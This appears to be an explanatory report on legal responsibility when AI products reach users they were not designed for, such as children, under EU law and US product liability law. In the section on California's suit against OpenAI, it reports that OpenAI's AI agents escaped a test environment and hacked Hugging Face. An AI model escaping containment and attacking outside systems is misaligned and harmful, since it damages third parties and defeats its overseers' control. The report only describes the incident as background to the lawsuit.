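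Asking the user a question doesn't always help. Some integrators feed a model's output directly into other software that expects a precise format, so a question would break the software and nobody would be there to answer it. A model in a toy can ask a three-year-old a question, but it can't rely on the answer.

### Inferring age from the conversation

A model can also look for clues that the user is a child, such as a mention of a teacher or a school friend. These clues don't have to be conclusive, because even a 2% chance that the user is a child can be enough to justify a gentler answer.

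However, many conversations lack clues, especially at the start. In KIDBench, implied cues improved answers only about half as much as stating the child's age did. Clues can also mislead. An adult who is learning English or has difficulty writing may sound like a child, and a model that responded by talking down to such adults would repeatedly do so to the same people. Simplifying the language, which these adults may welcome, is safer than withholding information.

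### Requiring integrators to declare their audience

The integrator usually knows more about its audience than a model can infer from one message. A developer could require every integrator to state its users' age range, their expected level of expertise and whether a professional will check the model's output. Integrators should be allowed to answer "unknown", and the model should not take a blank age field to mean that every user is an adult.

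Developers already offer settings for particular fields, but these don't identify the user. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations for its API, including options that search medical evidence and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A hospital pharmacist's reference tool and an app for worried parents are both healthcare products, but the same question about a dose may need a different answer in each.

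Describing the audience to a model can bias its output. Neumann and colleagues found more bias when a system prompt named a demographic group. They also had models rank groups in 40 scenarios about allocating resources, and naming the group in the system prompt could shift the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message. An integrator should therefore include only the audience details the model needs, such as an age range or reading level.

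An integrator can also declare the wrong audience, and users will find the mistake hard to correct because the model ranks their instructions below the integrator's. The rule that stops a pupil from overriding the maths tutor's instructions could also keep an adult learner in a mode meant for children. The user may not know which audience the integrator declared. Neumann and colleagues cite a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to customers. It tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

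An integrator can show users this assumption while keeping the rest of its prompt secret. The homework helper could display "Answers written for ages 14 to 18" beside the cartoon owl, with a link for reporting that the range is wrong. The nine-year-old might ignore it, but a parent who saw it would have a reason to tell the school.

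## Who is legally responsible in the European Union?

Telling users that the homework helper's answers are "written for ages 14 to 18" would also matter under European Union law, because a company's description of its product helps determine its duties. Two laws are especially relevant when an AI system reaches people it was not designed for. The AI Act sets rules for companies that build, sell or use AI, and regulators enforce them. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from companies in the supply chain, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

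### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system's intended purpose under the AI Act as the use its provider intends, including the setting and conditions of use. Evidence of that purpose includes instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements. If the education company's instructions specify ages 14 to 18 but its advertisements show a ten-year-old, a regulator can consider both.

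Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The nine-year-old who borrows her brother's tablet would probably fit this definition, although she is doing nothing wrong. However, the duty to assess such misuse applies to providers of high-risk systems, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

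A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and marking pupils' work. Explaining fractions is not on the list, but the helper would probably become high-risk if the education company added a feature that graded pupils for the school.

For high-risk systems, each role in the chain has its own duties.

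| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name | Assess and reduce risks, document and test the system, make human oversight possible, show that it meets the Act's requirements, and monitor it after sale |
| Importer | A company in the EU that brings in a system under a non-EU company's name | Check that the provider has done the required assessment and paperwork |
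| Distributor | Any other company that makes the system available in the EU | Check that the system carries the required marking and comes with instructions |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system, but not a person using it privately | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report serious incidents |

A reseller could be an importer or a distributor, depending on where the provider is based. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than these fixed roles suggest.

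### How a buyer becomes the provider

A company further down the chain can take over the provider's duties. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen:

1. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
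3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

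The original provider owes no cooperation or documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exception cancels the whole paragraph in which it appears, including the sentence that relieves the original provider of its role. But the exception's closing words mention only cooperation and documentation, so it was presumably meant to remove only those duties.

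Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model or other component for it. The rule has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. It exempts publishers of open-source tools, but not publishers of general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk product on downloaded weights may therefore need an agreement with the model's developer, even if the developer does not know the company exists.

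### A chatbot sold for screening job applicants

Suppose a developer sells a general chatbot under terms that clearly prohibit high-risk uses. A reseller then offers it to employers with the slogan "Find your ten best applicants in a minute". The software is the same, but screening applicants is on the high-risk list. On the most natural reading of Article 25, the advertisement alone changes the intended purpose and makes the reseller the provider.

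The reseller would then need to find out, for example, whether the chatbot marks down people who have career breaks or write in a second language. The developer knows most about the model's weaknesses, but because it prohibits this use, it has no duty to cooperate. The reseller could ask for the written agreement that suppliers are supposed to sign, but the developer has little reason to sign one for a use it forbids.

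This is reasonable if it stops the reseller from selling a product it can't assess. But any developer can avoid these requests by adding a sentence to its terms, which would also deprive careful recruitment companies of the information. A developer should not be able to exclude hiring in its terms and still promote the chatbot for it. Such promotion on its own website is evidence that hiring is part of the chatbot's intended purpose, whatever the terms say.

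Employers can also become providers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs after Microsoft has forbidden it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, said these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. It is unclear whether one recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot without permission changes the chatbot's purpose for the whole company. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the difficulty to "intended purpose", a concept from product safety law that is awkward to apply to a tool with no single aim.

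### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The new dates below are from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment or marking | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

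Article 25 is in the same chapter of the Act, so the reseller has about a year before it would take on a provider's duties. It may have longer, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Selling the same system to a new kind of customer is not obviously a change of design. In the meantime, employers must still comply with discrimination and data protection law.

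### What the developer of a general-purpose model owes

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, although those whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for regulators, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for those companies. Annex XII includes information on the training and test data where applicable, such as its type and provenance, but the Commission's documentation form reserves the description of the data's scope for regulators. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation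 duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The education company is entitled to Annex XII information as an integrator. The school district isn't, because it only uses the finished helper. A reseller that passes on access without building anything probably isn't either.

A developer outside Europe can also have these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they could apply even if the developer offers its model only outside the EU, when another company builds the model into a system sold in the EU. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU market. The integrator that brings the model into the EU then counts as the model's provider.

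The guidelines also cover companies that modify a model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Few integrators will come close to the threshold. Suppose the education company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on another ten million tokens of school material. At about six operations per parameter per token, a common approximation, this takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times as much. Writing a system prompt for nine-year-olds involves no training, so an integrator can give a model a completely different audience without approaching the threshold.

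The Commission could not enforce the developers' duties in their first year. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

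### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The AI Act's fines do not compensate them. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

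| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that puts its name on the product | The product is defective and causes damage |
| Maker of a component, such as an AI model | The component is defective and makes the product defective |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Company that handles storage, packing or dispatch | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
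| Distributor, such as a shop | The injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. The homework helper is intended for teenagers, which excludes the nine-year-old, but the directive's explanatory text says that foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. She could therefore have a claim if an unsafe answer injured her.

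The company could not defeat her claim by pointing to an age limit in its terms, because a contract can't exclude liability to an injured person. A warning is also not enough to make a defective product safe. Even if her brother contributed to the harm by lending her the tablet, a third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability.

Suppose a ten-year-old using the textbook publisher's workbook gets advice on extreme dieting and develops an eating disorder. The publisher is the manufacturer if the workbook carries its name. The education company and the model's developer could both be liable as component makers. The family could claim the full amount from any liable company, which could then try to recover a share from the others. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree in advance not to seek a share from that company.

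A component maker has a defence if the defect results from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The developer would have a good argument if its model answers children safely when given their age and neither company had provided the child's age. The argument would be much weaker if the prompt gave the right age and the model still recommended the diet.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers harmful advice, because it does not treat information as a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. Courts have not yet decided this, but software that generates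 dangerous advice is probably defective, especially since the new directive's explanatory text holds manufacturers responsible for harmful behaviour that a product develops unexpectedly.

The family would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, claimants will have fewer safety rules to cite.

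The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so the applicant unfairly rejected by the reseller's chatbot has no claim under it.

### Which countries are ready?

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

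Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December no government bill had reached its parliament. At least four countries were therefore ready in the week before the deadline, and others may have finished during the autumn.

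In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. They can also cover an older chatbot if an update changes it substantially, because the chatbot then counts as a new product.

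National laws will also differ on some points. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let companies avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Denmark wants to keep a rule that makes distributors prove they did not make a product dangerous.

### A new audience in the same risk category

When the textbook publisher offers the helper to children aged nine to eleven instead of teenagers, its purpose is still to explain homework. It does not become high-risk, so Article 25 does not apply. The publisher may count as a provider because it offers the system under its own name. But outside the high-risk category, the Act requires little of providers beyond making clear that users are talking to a machine, and it does not require anyone to test the helper with ten-year-olds.

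Other rules arguably fill this gap. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to consider children when they assess consumer products. The Product Liability Directive gives the publisher a financial reason to test, because its product is judged partly by the needs of ten-year-olds. A legal duty triggered by every new audience would also heavily burden a company that signs new customers each month.

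These rules still leave much uncovered. The ban targets exploitation, but the publisher was only careless. The safety regulation fits an app that parents buy better than software that a school district buys. Compensation requires an injury, so a distressed child whom the helper turns away has no claim unless a recognised condition or another covered injury results. The argument that existing law is enough is therefore fairly strong for serious injuries but weak for everyday failures, which may affect far more children.

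The Act gives more protection to people affected by high-risk systems. The instructions for these systems must, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for the specific groups it is intended for. A hospital with many elderly patients could learn from these figures that a sepsis model raises more false alerts for them. For AI in medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028.

### A developer with no contract with the seller

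The developer may never have dealt with the company that sells the final product, as OpenAI says was the case with one toymaker. This matters less for compensation, because liability for a defective product does not depend on a contract. An injured child's family can sue the importer or the company whose brand is on the box without knowing which AI model the product uses. They may also be able to sue a shop that won't name its supplier.

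A claim against the model's developer would be harder. The family would have to identify the model and show that it was defective. If an unauthorised reseller had brought the model into Europe, the developer might argue that it never placed the model on the EU market.

The absence of a contract is a bigger problem for prevention. The AI Act's duties to share information mostly apply between an integrator and its suppliers, or between a new provider and the original one. They don't require a developer to warn a school two contracts away, or the school to tell the developer about younger users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that putting the whole burden on one company makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. That could easily happen to a reseller whose supplier has excluded high-risk use.

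In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue companies at fault for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving such rules. Without them, the rejected applicant will probably have to bring a discrimination claim against the employer, which may know very little about how the reseller's chatbot ranked the candidates.

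## Who is legally responsible in the United States?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act or Product Liability Directive. People injured by an AI product usually have to sue under state law, much of which judges developed in cases about ordinary goods. Some of those cases asked whether a manufacturer is liable for harm involving people its product was not meant for. Two of the clearest concern fires that small children started with cigarette lighters.

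### Two fires in Pennsylvania

In October 1985, a three-year-old boy took a disposable lighter from his stepfather's trouser pocket while the family slept. He set fire to the bedding of his 11-month-old stepbrother, who was seriously injured. The parents sued the manufacturer, BIC, for not making the lighter childproof.

In *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), the plaintiffs sued BIC, a lighter manufacturer, under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the strict liability claim because children were not the lighter's intended users and nobody argued that it was unsafe for adults. But the court revived the negligence claim. For the purposes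 of the ruling, BIC had conceded that it could foresee children playing with lighters and could have made a safer one.

The court compared the harm with the cost of preventing it. According to federal estimates, such fires caused about 120 deaths and at least 750 injuries a year in the early 1980s. The total cost was $300 million to $375 million, or 60 to 75 cents for every lighter sold. A childproof mechanism that prevented half of that harm would be worth adding if it cost less than about 30 cents per lighter. The same comparison would apply to an education company that could protect younger children for a few cents per pupil.

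BIC had printed a warning on the packaging to keep its lighters away from children, and the mother had seen it. The negligence claim survived anyway, which suggests that an age limit in a chatbot's terms may not protect a company that could have made the product safer cheaply.

A federal court can only predict how a state's own judges would interpret state law, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reached the same result in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003). A two-year-old had taken a lighter from his mother's purse and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another child. The court dismissed the strict liability claim because the boy was not an intended user. It let the negligence claim go to a jury, mainly because the danger was serious and foreseeable and a child-resistant lighter would have cost little more to make.

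Neither ruling found a manufacturer liable. According to LexPlug's *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters*, the family in *Phillips* also lost its claim for punitive damages in 2005, because leaving out a safety feature was not outrageous enough. Other states' laws could be less favourable to families. The Sixth Circuit (1991), applying Kentucky law, ruled for a lighter manufacturer on negligence as well as strict liability.

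### How far outside the intended group?

Pennsylvania's highest court repeated in 2006 that strict liability covers only intended users, even if the manufacturer could foresee others. That rule relied on a strict separation of negligence from strict liability, which the court rejected in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014). CLM's *Pennsylvania Product Liability Resources* notes that courts may now reconsider the rule. Under *Tincher*, Pennsylvania courts can find a design defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh the cost of precautions. The intended user is only one consideration in judging what consumers expect.

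Some courts still consider whether the injured person was an intended user of the product. In *Muniz v. Stober* (2023), a machine for cutting plastic nearly severed a worker's hand. The manufacturer argued that he was not an intended user because his employer had barely trained him. The federal court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, since cutting plastic was his job. By the same reasoning, a nurse who missed the training session on a sepsis model would probably still be one of its intended users.

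Age labels have produced mixed results. LexPlug's *Metzgar v. Playskool, Inc* describes a 1994 case in which a child slightly younger than the age on the box choked on a toy block.

| Product | Intended users | Person involved | Was this person an intended user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette lighter | Adults | A two-year-old | No |
| Motorbike | Riders in a recommended age range | A child six years too young | No |
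| Wooden blocks | Children from 18 months to five years | A child slightly under 18 months | Possibly; the label didn't settle it |
| Plastic-cutting machine | Industrial workers | A worker with informal training | The manufacturer failed to show that he wasn't |

The nine-year-old who borrows her brother's homework helper is five years younger than its stated age range, so her case is closer to that of the child on the motorbike than the child with the blocks. If an unsafe answer injured her, a Pennsylvania court that applied the 2006 rule would probably reject a strict liability claim. She could still claim negligence. Tort Talk (2018), a legal blog, describes a ruling that left this claim open to foreseeable but unintended users. Her family would then have to prove that the company was careless, which the EU's directive would not require.

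### What the lighter standard achieved

Lawsuits are a slow way to make products safer. The Third Circuit ruled on BIC's lighter seven years after the fire, and then only sent the case back for further proceedings. Meanwhile, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was developing an industry-wide standard, which applies to disposable and novelty lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994.

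The standard requires manufacturers to test lighters on children aged 42 to 51 months. The test lighters contain no fuel and give off a sound or light when a child operates them. At least 85% of the children must fail to operate the lighter within a set time.

In *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) compared fires from before and after the change. Children under five started 71% of cigarette-lighter fires involving child play in the earlier sample and 48% in the later one. After adjusting for population changes, the researchers calculated that fires started by under-fives had fallen by 58% relative to those started by older children. They estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

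The comparison with older children makes this fairly strong evidence, because better smoke alarms or a decline in smoking would probably have affected both groups. In CPSC figures, too, deaths linked to children under five fell from 170 in 1994 to 40 in 1998, while the other deaths in fires from lighter play rose from 60 to 90.

Regulators could copy the standard's most unusual feature, which is that manufacturers test a product for adults on the children who are not supposed to have it. For a chatbot, they could set a maximum rate of harmful answers in long conversations with testers posing as children. This test would be harder to design than the one for lighters. A lighter has one dangerous function, and making it stiffer is only a small inconvenience to adults, but a chatbot can do harm in many ways and some safeguards would also withhold information that adults need.

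### Three doctrines for products with several suppliers

The lighter cases involved a finished product. When one company supplies a model and another sells the product, courts can draw on three older doctrines about shared supply chains, though the details vary by state.

A **component supplier** is generally not liable when someone else builds a dangerous product with its part. For example, the maker of a standard electric motor isn't liable for the bad design of a saw that uses it. The two main exceptions are when the part itself is defective and when the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it into the product in a way that made the product defective.

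A developer that sells a model through an API could argue that it supplied a component that wasn't defective, and that a toymaker chose to put it in a teddy bear. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) supports part of this argument by treating the choice of audience as a decision made at deployment, often by a different company from the one that trained the model. But if the toymaker's prompt said that the user was four years old and the model still described bondage, the family could argue that the model was defective. If the developer's engineers had helped write the prompt and choose the filters, the exception for substantial involvement might apply.

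The comparison with a motor is weak in two ways. A motor's maker loses control of it after the sale, while a developer that runs its own API processes every request and can change the model or cut off the customer. Buyers can also check a motor against a specification, but it is hard to judge whether a model is sound in isolation because the safety of its answer may depend on who asked the question. The comparison works better for downloaded weights, which the developer no longer controls.

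**The knowledgeable intermediary.** A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who knows the patient. Courts have extended similar reasoning to suppliers of industrial materials. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can leave it to a buyer to warn people further along the chain if the supplier either warned the buyer adequately or knew that the buyer understood the danger, and if relying on the buyer was reasonable.

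This could help a developer that sells to a hospital software company with its own clinical staff, but it would help less if the developer knows nothing about the customer. When PIRG signed up for API access as a toymaker, four of the five developers asked no substantive questions. A developer that hasn't asked what a customer is building will struggle to show that it reasonably relied on that customer's expertise.

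Comparing integrators to doctors also gives them too much credit. A doctor has a licence and examines the patient, but a small education company may never meet a pupil. The textbook publisher that licenses the company's helper may know even less about the model's weaknesses. Each extra company in the chain therefore makes it less reasonable to assume that a warning will get through.

**The duty to warn.** A seller generally has to warn about dangers that it knows or should know about and that users wouldn't recognise. According to CLM, sellers in Pennsylvania don't have to warn of obvious, generally known dangers or teach a beginner how the product works. In 1990, the state's supreme court applied this approach to electrical equipment for qualified electricians, who already knew the danger of exposed live wires.

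By that reasoning, a developer might not have to tell experienced programmers that language models can invent facts, but pupils may not know this. A three-year-old with a talking bear can't read a warning, so the toymaker would have to warn the parent. If the toymaker could fix the fault cheaply, a warning might not be enough.

A model's dangers, unlike a lighter's, can also change after the sale. The developer may update the model every few months and discover new faults in the old version. The developer can email all its API customers on the same day, which is an advantage over a lighter manufacturer, but the customers' own users are harder to reach.

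### *Garcia*: a claim against the supplier of the technology

The best-known US test of these ideas for a chatbot is a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged design defects in the app. She also declined to hold yet that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't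 Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this decision, including that Google invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating its models. Google argued that Garcia hadn't identified any Google component in the app, and denied creating, designing or managing any part of it.

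The ruling was narrower than Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, suggested. He called it historic because Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure, but Google's alleged ties to Character.AI were much closer than a developer's ties to an ordinary API customer. A developer that had only sold access to its model could therefore argue that its case was different.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle the case before any jury had decided whether the allegations were true. ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

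The 2025 ruling is therefore useful to other families but doesn't bind other courts. It also didn't address what happens when a model reaches an excluded user, because Character.AI accepted users aged 13 and over when Setzer joined.

### Other rulings

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants. Blycha and colleagues explain that the 2024 ruling only let the plaintiff pursue a claim that the software vendor had acted as the employer's agent, so Hilbert overstates the result in saying that a company "was held liable". The ruling could still help rejected applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer. Hilbert notes that it is unclear whether the same reasoning could apply to the company that trained the underlying model.

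Since 1996, a law known as Section 230 has protected online platforms from most claims about content that other people post. According to Hilbert, the judge in the social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta* ruled that the law doesn't protect a platform's own design choices, including failures to verify age. A jury then awarded damages against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. A company that fails to notice under-age users of a chatbot could face a similar argument about its design.

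### What states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the grounds. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) cites ChatGPT's parental controls in its first footnote. Later in June, OpenAI said it was cooperating with a separate investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

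*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, is about harm to outsiders, not users. That July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, so the dispute is mainly about responsibility. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

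California is suing OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

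This case is relevant because a public nuisance claim concerns harm to the public and doesn't depend on a contract. The case doesn't involve resale or under-age users, and OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no integrator shares the blame. But if a court accepts the public nuisance argument, states might try it against developers whose models cause widespread harm through other companies' products. A court could still decide that a developer several contracts away had too little control.

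### California's statutes

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places duties on the "operator" of a companion chatbot, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in the state. The operator must have a published procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from sending that user sexually explicit images or suggestions. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

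The operator will often be an integrator. A developer that only supplies a model through an API is probably not the operator of its customers' apps, although it is the operator of any companion chatbot that it offers itself. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. A homework helper that sticks to school subjects is therefore probably outside it, but a talking bear that remembers a child could be covered. (The state's separate ban on selling certain AI toys starts in January 2027.)

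The duties specific to minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, which gives it little reason to find out. AB 1043, the California law on age signals from devices, should reduce this problem, because it treats a company that receives a signal as knowing the user's age range. If the nine-year-old used a companion app on her brother's tablet, the signal would wrongly put her in his age bracket, 13 to 15, but she would still be entitled to the protections for minors.

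Another California law, AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers developers, integrators and deployers, but it doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Each can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or was less at fault than another company. If the textbook publisher's workbook gave a child dangerous diet advice, the publisher couldn't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously, but it could still blame the model's developer.

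### Bills before Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from them. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

The bill would give a deployer a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But a company that gives the same model to younger children without retraining it could argue that it had not modified the system. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to escape responsibility unreasonably, which could help a small integrator that has no power to negotiate a large developer's terms. The bill is pending in December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends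 in early January unless lawmakers pass it first.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it would apply to a child harmed by a chatbot's bad advice, because the child is a user and not obviously a third party.

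Transformer also describes two other major proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Like the SAFE AI Act, they would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026, so an injured user's rights still depend largely on which state's law applies.

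## How should responsibility be divided along the chain?

European and American laws differ on who must pay when an AI system harms someone it was not designed for. How a law divides responsibility also affects what companies do before anyone is hurt, such as which tests they run and how closely they check who uses their products.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the textbook publisher's workbook gives a ten-year-old dangerous advice about dieting. The developer had published an age limit, the education company had written a careful prompt for teenagers, and the publisher had asked for shorter sentences. Each step was reasonable, but no company had clearly taken responsibility for testing the finished workbook.

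This is known as the problem of many hands. Hopkins and colleagues trace warnings about it in computing to 1996. They argue that AI supply chains can create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the developer blames the way a customer used its model, the customer blames the model, and the injured person goes from one support desk to the next. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that the same thing happens inside a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share responsibility.

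Giving one company more duties doesn't mean giving another fewer. The publisher can have a full duty to test with children while the developer has a full duty to disclose what it knows. Compensation is different because the total is fixed, so when one company pays more, another pays less.

### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job.

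One engineer who worked on general tools compared the work to making pipe machinery that a customer uses to produce gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who had built translation demos from ready-made parts, thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side" and expected the next engineer to know about bias. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence clients was much closer to the users, but was relieved that programme managers dealt with them.

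Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that each team can ignore the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable but encourages engineers to treat the people affected as someone else's concern. The engineers still cared about how their software was used. One team had removed parts of its tool that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector into a facial recognition system. Another engineer wanted to be told where the software was used and for what purpose.

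The researchers found some of the engineers through existing contacts and interviewed them before ChatGPT's release, so the study can't show how common these views are now. But it suggests that a rule should specify what each company has to do. If a law only requires "appropriate" care from everyone, each company may assume that the next one will provide it.

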